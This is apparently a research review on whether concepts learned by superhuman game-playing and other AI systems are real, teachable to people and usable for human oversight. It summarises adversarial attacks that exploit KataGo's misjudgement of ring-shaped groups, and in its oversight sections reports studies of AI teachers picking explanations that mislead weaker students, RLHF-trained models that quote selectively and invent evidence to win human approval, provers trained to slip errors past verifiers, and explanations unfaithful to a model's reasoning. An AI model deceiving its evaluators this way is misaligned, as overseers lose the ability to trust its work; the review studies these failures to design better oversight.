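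Results alone can't reveal whether professionals as a group have improved, because one player's win is another's loss however well both play. Shin and colleagues therefore used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, as an outside judge. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, they compared KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move with its estimate for the best move it could find:

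quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

Average move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the novel move, the first to make the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, novel moves came sooner than the earlier trend would predict. They also improved more than other moves, gaining 1.11 points on average compared with 0.60. Before the change, a novel move was typically 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was 0.09 points worse.

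Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, in several ways that resemble the use of held-out cases. They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed an improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game on record. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records and dated them just before 2016, so that moves people might have copied would not count as novel. The rise in novelty barely changed.

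These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, as Shin and colleagues conclude, but they can't rule out every kind of copying. A player may have memorised a move that another program preferred, or one that KataGo ranked second. Using KataGo as the judge is also a problem if it shares preferences with the programs that players studied, because some of the apparent improvement could then be players adopting those preferences without becoming stronger.

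Even if all of the improvement is real, we can't tell from it which concepts people learned. Professionals gained access to many new ideas at about the same time, and no comparable group went without them. The records contain moves but not the reasons for them. Players could also have improved without learning any new concept, for instance by using the programs to find their own mistakes or by becoming more willing to experiment. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made play more novel and whether the novelty made it better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, concluded that seeing an AI's reasoning processes seems to improve people's decisions, but this finding is also about the programs' general influence. The grandmaster trial was far smaller, but it at least tied each lesson to a particular candidate concept.

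Players do credit the programs with particular ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, describes a famous move from the second game against Lee. Go players learn to make a shoulder hit, a move placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge. He also says professionals now study and use corner patterns that AlphaGo Zero, a later version, developed in place of traditional ones.

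Researchers could follow one of these patterns through the records, counting how often professionals played it before and after 2016 and how often they rejected it in similar positions where it would have been a mistake. If players became better at telling the two kinds of position apart, they learned when the pattern works as well as how to play it. To attribute that improvement to the program, researchers would also need to know which players had studied the pattern and when, and compare them with equally strong players who had not yet seen it.

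## Whether a teachable concept is a real one

Professionals who adopt a program's corner pattern assume that it is good Go and not just a habit of the program. A pass on the student test invites the same assumption, that the concept is real and describes more than its teacher. The argument from teachability to reality has four steps:

1. The student improved on unseen cases.
2. It therefore acquired something general.
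3. What carries over to a different learner is not a quirk of the teacher.
4. What is not a quirk of the teacher holds of the world.

Each step is reasonable, and each has counterexamples, several of which come from Go.

### Who marks the answers

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point that touches it. KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used as a judge, is far stronger than any person but often misjudges this danger when the group forms a large ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program only to beat KataGo. The second program gets KataGo to build a ring around a smaller group, then captures the ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat the second program. KataGo typically estimated its own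 chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside KataGo that marks such rings as safe, and teaches it to a weaker network using KataGo's evaluations. The researcher then tests the student on 20 new rings, all of them doomed. The student could get all 20 right if its answers are graded by agreement with KataGo, even though a referee who played the games out to see which rings survive would find all 20 answers wrong.

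Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The closest evidence is in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online post about the attack. One of the researchers reports there that the team trained networks of a modified design on KataGo's past games, and that this did not reduce the weakness.

A teacher model's policy and search can also disagree about the best move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) works out which move each layer of Leela Chess Zero's network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final policy chose another. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the policy usually chose a quiet move instead. Yet the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the winning move 93 per cent of its visits on average.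 A student taught from the final policy, as the AlphaZero students were, would probably learn to avoid these sacrifices, while a student taught from the search would learn to play them.

Leela's caution helps in some positions and hurts in others. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations to make it less cautious, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. A student that learned the caution would improve in most games and get worse in a recognisable kind of position. We would see both effects only if the student's marks were based on results.

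### What counts as general

Even when the test is marked honestly, success on unseen cases doesn't settle what the student learned. Nelson Goodman gave the classic reason in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Holding back some of today's emeralds as a test doesn't help, because both rules give the right answer for those too.

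Goodman's answer was that people are justified in extending a word to new cases if they have often done so before, as with "green". He called such words entrenched. This answer fits superhuman concepts poorly, because they have no such history among people. Goodman let a new word inherit some entrenchment from related older words, but that favours the concepts closest to what people already know.

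Networks also have something like entrenchment, since their structure and training make some patterns easier to extend than others. A student built like its teacher will probably extend a lesson the way the teacher would. If the held-out cases come from the same source as the lessons, the intended concept and a grue-like rival may fit all of them equally well.

Something similar happened when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair KataGo. Over nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest attacking program and then trained the attacker against the improved network. Each improved network soon won more than 95 per cent of new games against the attacker used to train it, so by the standard of held-out cases it had learned to handle rings. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train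 the final network, beat that network in 81 per cent of games. The attacker's success fell to 4 per cent when the network searched eight times as many positions, but a different attacker won 42 per cent of games against a much deeper search. The attackers varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, changes that people find subtle and no harder to defend against. The network had learned something that applied to unseen games but was narrower than an amateur's concept.

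The chess variant Chess960 is a convenient way to test a student where such rivals disagree. It shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game starts, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the rules of movement and most strategic principles intact. A grue-like rival to "this knight has a secure outpost" would be "this knight has a secure outpost of the sort that arises from the usual starting position". The two concepts apply to the same knights in ordinary games but can differ in Chess960.

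Lomasov and colleagues had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six human concepts, and used probes to look for these concepts in their grandmaster-strength network. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for probes that use a sparse direction like those in the AlphaZero study:

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
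|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| Pawn advances on the king's side | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Pawn advances on the queen's side | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

Accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe when the test moved to Chess960, less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But probes trained on Chess960 itself (last column) averaged only 72.0 per cent, slightly below the 73.9 per cent for probes carried over from standard chess, perhaps because they had far fewer positions to learn from. The drop from standard chess could therefore mean that Chess960 positions are harder to read, rather than that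 the directions were tied to the usual starting position.

The study probed a network rather than teaching a student. A version with a student would teach the concept in standard chess and test the student in Chess960. If the student failed, the concept might still be real but narrower than it seemed, because some correct knowledge about where pieces belong applies only when they start in their usual places.

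### Mistakes that several learners share

A student that is an earlier copy of its teacher can pick up accidents of training through hidden signals, so its success is weak evidence that a concept is real. Success with an unrelated student seems much better evidence, because that student would have to make the same mistake independently, though separate Go programs sometimes do make the same mistakes.

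The attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs it had not trained against. According to an experienced Go player in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, all the neural Go programs of the time shared the flaw and misjudged the same final positions. The player attributes the low win rates to the other programs happening to choose different moves on the way there, which disrupted the sequences the attacker had memorised. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat both Leela Zero and KataGo.

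One suspected cause of the flaw was the convolutional design these programs share, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with a hybrid that can also relate distant points directly. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the attacker beat the convolutional network 70.44 per cent of the time and the hybrid 23.91 per cent. The convolutional network developed the flaw without training on KataGo's play.

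The hybrid's understanding was limited too. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0 for every point would give an error of about 1, so the hybrid did no better on rings than this constant prediction.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, with no convolutional backbone, entirely on its own games until it reached roughly top human level. An attacker retrained against it won 78 per cent of games. Ju and colleagues had not retrained their attacker against the hybrid, so the 23.91 per cent may understate the hybrid's weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the flaw, because the network only meets an opponent with the same blind spots. Self-play can't be the whole explanation,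 because the convolutional network trained on human games had the flaw too. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so later ones may differ.

The belief that these rings are safe is therefore not a quirk of one teacher, and it is still false. It belongs to a family of learners. The best defence of the argument is that such cases are uncommon and that agreement between learners remains evidence. How much evidence depends on how independent they are. By Bayes' rule,

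odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if real) / P(pass if not real)

Suppose a student passes 80 per cent of the time when a concept is real and 20 per cent when it isn't (the figures are invented). One pass multiplies the odds that the concept is real by 4. Three passes by independent students multiply them by 64. If the three students share so many weaknesses that they always pass or fail together, three passes multiply them only by 4.

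### Real features that people cannot see

Image classifiers are the opposite case, in which networks share knowledge that is true but invisible to people. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter patterns that help classify ordinary pictures. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as mere defects.

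In their definitions, a feature f gives each picture x a number, and y is 1 if the picture belongs to a category and −1 if it doesn't. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an adversary has made the worst small change to every picture. Suppose f is always 1 or −1 and matches y for 80 per cent of pictures. The average is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If the adversary can always push f to the wrong value with a small change, the average falls to −1, so the feature is not robustly useful.

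Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a second network could learn from such features alone. They took pictures from ten categories, chose a new label for each picture and adjusted its pixels slightly until an ordinary network gave that label. A dog picture relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog, so the whole collection seems mislabelled to a person. They trained the second network on this collection, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

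The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the false labels were random, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. In a harder version, every picture in one category received the same false label, so learning from the visible object, such as a dog, would lead the network to a wrong answer. It still got 43.7 per cent right. It must have learned faint patterns that the first network's adjustments had added, and the same patterns must occur in normal pictures, where they go with the correct category.

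This is close to testing a student against correct labels that did not come from the teacher. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on pictures adjusted in this way, so shared starting weights are unlikely to explain the learning. By contrast, Preetum Nakkiran, whom they cite, built small changes that fool one network but not others, and these changes could not be used to train a good classifier. Teaching a second network therefore helped to distinguish patterns in the pictures from defects in one network.

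A later reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), disputes that the invisible patterns are real. The researchers trained four kinds of learner on them. One learned from labels, as before. The other three learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture, and the researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what these three had learned. They divided each learner's accuracy by the accuracy the same kind of learner reached with ordinary pictures, and used the lowest of the four results as the score. The invisible patterns scored 0.307 and the visible ones 0.791. With labels alone, the two had been almost equal, at 0.823 and 0.854. The paper calls the invisible patterns shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

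Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests how to settle the dispute. Dennett held that a pattern is real, whether or not a particular observer can detect it, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. The description may have exceptions. Listing 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. If a rule gets 900 of them right, listing the 100 exceptions takes about 470 bits, so the description is shorter as long as stating the rule takes less than about 530. A rule that gets only 550 right saves about 7 bits, and stating it would almost always take more than that. Someone who relies on a real pattern can also predict new items better than by guessing.

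By this measure, the invisible features are real because they predict the categories of ordinary pictures. Dennett's account may also explain Li and colleagues' result. A faint pattern can make a list of labels much shorter but barely shorten a description of the pictures, and learners without labels are in effect trying to describe the pictures. The features are real patterns in how pictures relate to categories, but they are not meaningful to people.

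The same account explains the mistake about rings in Go. "Large rings are safe" is a short and accurate description of KataGo's evaluations, but a bad description of what happens to the rings. Both the evaluations and the outcomes are data, so a researcher who claims that a concept is a real pattern has to say which data it describes.

### A sound rule that examples cannot teach

A student can also fail the test when the concept is true, and limited capacity is not the only reason. Suppose a machine encrypts each parcel's number with a secret 128-bit key and sends the parcel left or right depending on the first bit of the result. The rule is short and has no exceptions, and anyone who has the key can predict where every parcel will go.

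A student that sees only parcels and their directions has no practical way to learn this rule if the cipher is secure. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) how to build such rules from standard cryptographic assumptions. No efficient learner can predict the rule's output on a new case noticeably better than by guessing, even if it can choose which other cases to learn from.

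The parcels give the student enough information to identify the key. Each one rules out about half of the wrong keys, so after 138 parcels the chance that any wrong key still fits is about 1 in 1,000. The obstacle is finding the right key among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

A student told the key would learn the rule immediately, so researchers whose student fails to learn from examples should let the teacher state the rule, if it can. The teacher could also pass the key through a private code in its choice of parcels, and the rule the student learned would still be real. Such collusion means the student's success is no longer evidence that the concept is real, but it doesn't show that the concept is unreal.

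This case is unlikely to arise in a network that acquired its concept through ordinary training, because the network faced the same obstacle as the student. Hidden keys are a serious possibility only for rules that someone built into a system or gave it directly. For most concepts found inside a trained network, the teacher's training shows that the concept can be learned with enough data and computation, so a student's failure may just mean that it had too little of either.

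### Scoring concepts on the board

Press and Golubev's test of chess rules already includes near misses and marks that don't come from the teacher, two of the remedies these cases suggest. The best language model averaged 0.296 out of 1 when it chose from rules it had tested beforehand, compared with 0.031 when it proposed rules on the spot.

The chance level for these averages is about 0.35, which is what tossing a coin for each board would give, because only the worst of the three groups counts and each has eight boards. Most real rules do worse because they give the same answer on nearly all the boards from one game, which scores close to zero on at least one group. One rule's score of 0.875 is more impressive. It was right on at least seven of the eight boards in every group, which coin tosses would do about once in 23,000 tries, though the true odds are less extreme because boards from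 one game resemble one another.

Press and Golubev also checked whether the score measures useful chess knowledge. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten rules and used each one to pick the better of two continuations. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's choice more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

People's preferences followed the score less closely. Fifteen titled players chose between pairs of explanations, and they preferred the higher-scoring one in 61 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 50 to 72 per cent, so the preference is barely distinguishable from chance. The figure rose to 78 per cent on questions where all the players agreed. Some rules evidently predict good positions without seeming like good explanations to experts, as happened to a greater degree with the invisible image features.

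The method also works for Go, where the best model averaged 0.314. However, KataGo supplies the evaluations, so a rule that treated large rings of stones as safe would get credit for matching KataGo's mistakes.

### Changes that would strengthen a pass

If researchers can't grade by results and must use another program as the judge, that program should differ from the teacher in design and training. KataGo, for example, would score Leela Zero as correct on an error that both programs make. The teacher's final policy is a particularly poor standard for grading if the teacher's own search contradicts it.

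Some held-out cases should come from changed conditions, such as Chess960, and others from an opponent that searches for failures. Researchers need to train this opponent after the student's lessons end. KataGo's repaired networks did well against every attacker they had trained against, but the repair did not hold up against newly trained attackers.

The students should differ from the teacher and from one another in design, training data and way of learning. Human students are valuable even when they are weaker than every network, because amateurs judge the rings correctly. But researchers shouldn't reject a concept just because people fail to learn it, since there are real patterns that people can't perceive.

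Finally, researchers should test some concepts they know to be false in the same way. KataGo's error about rings could be one of them. If it passes, the test can't detect errors of that kind. By testing enough false concepts, researchers can estimate how often they pass. Suppose that one candidate in ten is real, that real concepts pass 80 per cent of the time and that false ones pass 40 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of the concepts that pass are then real. If stricter marks, cases and students cut the pass rate for false concepts to 4 per cent, the share rises to 69 per cent. Even if the stricter test also rejected a quarter of the real concepts that used to pass, the share would be about 63 per cent.

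## Whether a teachable concept can be overseen

People can learn a real concept and still be unable to supervise a system that uses it. To supervise the system, they must be able to notice when it is using the concept, predict what it will do as a result, and judge whether the outcome is good. A single test score is weak evidence of each ability, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid. It has learned to recognise states that look normal but where one line's failure would bring down several others. Engineers have no name for these states, so researchers call them brittle and teach the concept with prototypes. They then show the engineers 100 new snapshots of the grid, half of them brittle, and mark the answers with a simulator independent of the AI system. The engineers' score rises from 55 to 85.

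### Noticing, predicting and judging

The score of 85 shows that engineers can usually recognise a brittle state when given a snapshot and asked about it, but nobody asks them at work. Suppose the system makes 10,000 switching decisions a month, and 100 of them depend on brittleness. Even if engineers classify 85 per cent of each kind correctly, they will flag 85 of those 100 decisions and 1,485 of the others, so only about one flag in 18 will be right.

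The system may also act in a brittle state for an unrelated reason, such as disconnecting a line because a repair crew is due. To test directly whether engineers notice when a decision depends on brittleness, researchers could rerun past decisions with the concept's direction removed from the system's activations. The decisions that changed would be the ones that depended on brittleness, and engineers could try to pick them out.

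An engineer who recognises brittleness can't tell from that alone how the system will respond. The system might disconnect a line, start a gas plant or pay a factory to shut down for an hour. Testers can ask engineers to predict the action instead of the label, much as researchers asked grandmasters for a move in the AlphaZero trial. But predicting a single action is easier than predicting a sequence. If engineers predict each action correctly 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will get ten in a row right only about 20 per cent of the time.

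Judging whether a decision is good is a separate skill. Disconnecting a line might prevent a regional blackout but leave a hospital on its emergency generator, and the snapshots contain no decisions of that kind. If researchers added some, and 95 of every 100 were good, an engineer who approved everything would score 95 per cent. Researchers therefore need to include many bad decisions, some of them based on teachable errors like KataGo's error about large rings, and count separately how many of the bad decisions engineers reject.

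### Teaching dialogues

One way to build these abilities is to have the system do the teaching. Kim and colleagues (2025) describe what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model converses with a person, keeps track of what the person knows, and uses that to help them understand the model. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept at the edge of the player's ability and sets puzzles to find out what the player has missed.

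On the grid, the system might give an engineer ten states to classify. If she misclassifies every one where the trouble starts at a transformer, it would show her more of those. At the end, she would predict how the system classifies new states. This tests prediction directly, at least for the concept itself. A tutor that adapts to each engineer should also need fewer examples than a fixed lesson.

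The proposal is untested, and its examples are hypothetical. Kim and colleagues also note that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, so a model could teach a clear account of brittleness that doesn't match its own decisions. They concede that the approach may not suit deceptive models. Their partial remedy is "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter the model's internal workings during the conversation and compare its explanations with what changes. If the system told engineers that it disconnected a line because of brittleness, they could switch off the internal direction that represents brittleness and check whether it still disconnected the line.

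### New words for machine concepts

People can discuss a concept's brittleness more easily once the concept has a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar words make machine concepts look more human than they are. Researchers once found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. An invented word would have reminded them that the network's concept probably differs from the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that a long description would not work as well as a new word, because words can be combined to make others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

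Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, show how to teach a language model a new word for a concept. They added a word to Gemma, a small open model from Google, and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. They left every other weight unchanged. The training used 2,100 examples in which the prompt used the new word to ask for a kind of answer and the response displayed the concept, such as flattery or brevity.

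They could then ask Gemma what the word meant. To check its description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words reproduced 92 per cent of the average difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, compared with 83 per cent for Gemma's descriptions and 39 per cent for its best one-word synonyms.

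A description can pass this check without meaning anything to a person. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply from Gemini, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. They could see that "lack" was odd because they already knew that the original word stood for brevity. They would not already know what a superhuman concept meant, so only a test on people could show whether the description had taught people anything.

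The new words are also of limited help in noticing when a concept applies to the model's decisions. In these experiments, the model could take the words as input but not produce them, so it could not label one of its own decisions "brittle". Even if it could, someone would still have to check whether the label was accurate.

### Notes that people can use

Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which people end up with the machine's knowledge in a form they can apply themselves. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version. A computer searches for a set of notes, z, that people find plausible and that would let them label known cases correctly. Each candidate gets the score

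score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the probability people assign to the notes before they see any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person using the notes assigns to the correct label y for case x, and the sum runs over all the labelled cases. People could not judge millions of candidate notes, so models trained to imitate their judgements estimate both probabilities. People then use the highest-scoring notes to label new cases, and a final model learns to imitate their labels.

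In Barnes's example, every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow. A network may learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People find it far more plausible that a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, so that rule is preferred if both fit the labelled photographs equally well.

The protection weakens if the two rules don't fit the labels equally well. Suppose people consider the wolf-like rule 100 times as probable as the snow rule, which gives it a lead of 4.6 in natural logarithms. But white pixels are easier to judge, so people using the snow rule give the correct labels a probability of 0.92, against 0.90 with the wolf-like rule. The wolf-like rule's lead then shrinks by 0.022 per photograph. It is ahead by 2.4 after 100 photographs but behind by 2.0 after 300, when the search would choose the snow rule.

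If the scheme worked for the grid, engineers with the notes could predict for themselves what would happen if the system disconnected a line, and judge the decision by their own forecast instead of the system's. Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal rather than an algorithm. The largest doubt is whether the knowledge can be put into words at all. A text containing everything a vision network knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear what notes would help a person with protein folding. A superhuman concept may also look implausible to people at first, in which case the first term of the score counts against it.

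The notes could instead be an annotated network. A blind person could hardly label dogs from instructions about pixels, but could do so from the outputs of circuits marked "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat". But the annotations would have to be right. A snow detector labelled "husky" would be just as accurate on the original photographs, and people would have to catch the mistake by noticing that the ear and coat circuits contribute nothing to its output.

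### Teachers that mislead

A tutor that can tell which explanations will help a student can also tell which will hurt. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tested both uses with two language models of different sizes. The smaller one answered yes-or-no questions that call for several facts. On some questions it reasoned from the larger model's explanation instead of its own. The larger model chose those questions by estimating, from a few examples of the student's past answers,

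expected benefit = P(student is right with the teacher's explanation) − P(student is right without it)

Here are the student's accuracies, in per cent, as the share of questions with a teacher's explanation rises:

| Teacher's method | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations, random questions | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary explanations, highest expected benefit first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
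| Deceptive explanations, highest expected benefit first | 58.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary explanations, lowest expected benefit first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

In the last row the student does no better than guessing, although nobody had prompted the teacher to write anything false. The teacher gave its usual explanations, including its usual mistakes, but chose the questions where its explanation was most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The effect disappears at 100 per cent because every question then gets an explanation, so the teacher's choice no longer matters.

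Deliberately false explanations did much less harm. To get these, Saha and colleagues gave the teacher examples of wrong answers with plausible but false reasons, and it wrote more in the same style. The student scored at most 3.2 points lower than with ordinary explanations on the same schedule, and always higher than it did alone. A reviewer who checked explanations for signs of intent to deceive could therefore have missed the more harmful teacher.

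The student could see the teacher's explanation while answering these questions, so the experiment measures the effect of bad advice, not of bad lessons. The teacher also had the correct answers when it estimated the benefit. Still, the result suggests that in teaching dialogues, someone other than the system should choose at least some of the cases it explains and all of the cases in the final test.

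The Island Game explanations that made people play worse show that a teacher can do harm without being hostile. Training can also produce misleading explanations that nobody asked for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly wrote simple tests.

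Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the code, with ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The evaluators had become worse at their job:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
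|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators in the first row ended up less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained models quoted selectively, invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

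Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

Engineers' scores for judging the grid system's decisions can go out of date. They might reject most bad decisions in a test today, but if the operator then trains the system to win their approval, they may reject far fewer next year, even if they have forgotten nothing. They would need a new test after each round of training, scored by how the decisions turned out.

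### Training a strong model to convince a weak checker

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. In the main runs, pretraining the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the prover.

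The prover earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly. These had to be correct when it played the helpful role and wrong when it played the sneaky role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training material before the next round, so a trick that worked once was less likely to work again. They aimed for completeness, which means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it. In practice, they could only approximate both.

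In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI asked 75 people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without scratch paper or a calculator. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they had with the original model's. After training with the verifier, a small network, the helpful prover produced correct solutions more often than the original model, and people judged them about as accurately. No person rated the solutions for clarity during training, so what made them easier for the small network also seems to have made them easier for people.

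The method made solutions easier to check but kept only half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Nobody knows where a human checking a superhuman system would fall on that scale.

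The helpful and sneaky provers are one network with two prompts, so the training that makes its honest work clearer also gives it practice in writing subtle errors. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study may be flawed because its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or more skilled.

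Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. The translator was penalised for changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, while a single prover trained in roughly the older way was right 22.3 per cent of the time. Part of that gap may be because the single prover had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, though they observed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

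They call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time, but its reasons can differ from the solver's. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legible work, which people can check, from an account of how the model reasoned. A translator for the grid system might show convincingly that disconnecting a line keeps every load within limits, even though the system chose that line because of electricity prices. Engineers could judge the decision well without noticing why the system made it.

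### What an honest pass leaves out

Even if the system teaches honestly and an independent simulator marks the test, the engineers may learn only part of the concept. A grid can be brittle because its lines are overloaded or, more rarely, because power is swinging slowly between two regions. Suppose 90 of 100 held-out cases involve overloads and 10 involve swings. Engineers who get 85 overload cases right and every swing case wrong score 85, the same as engineers who make 15 scattered mistakes, but the first group would miss every decision that the system based on a swing.

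A model's description of a concept can omit some of what the model knows about it, as Gemma's description of one of its new words shows. The word made Gemma use "like" very often in its answers. The word itself reproduced 103 per cent of the intended change, but Gemma's description of it reproduced only 32 per cent.

Researchers can estimate what people have yet to learn by giving them and the system the same cases and seeing where the system does better. If it does better mainly on a recognisable group of cases, people can be taught about that group next. If nobody can describe the group, the system can still be made safe in two ways, according to a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis of Christiano's scheme. Either the gap between people's knowledge and the system's is smaller than the available safety margins, or developers find a way to make the system act only on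 knowledge people can interpret. The final step of Barnes's procedure attempts the second, because the model people end up using imitates people who had only the notes. The grid would then lose whatever protection the system's unexplained knowledge of swings had provided.

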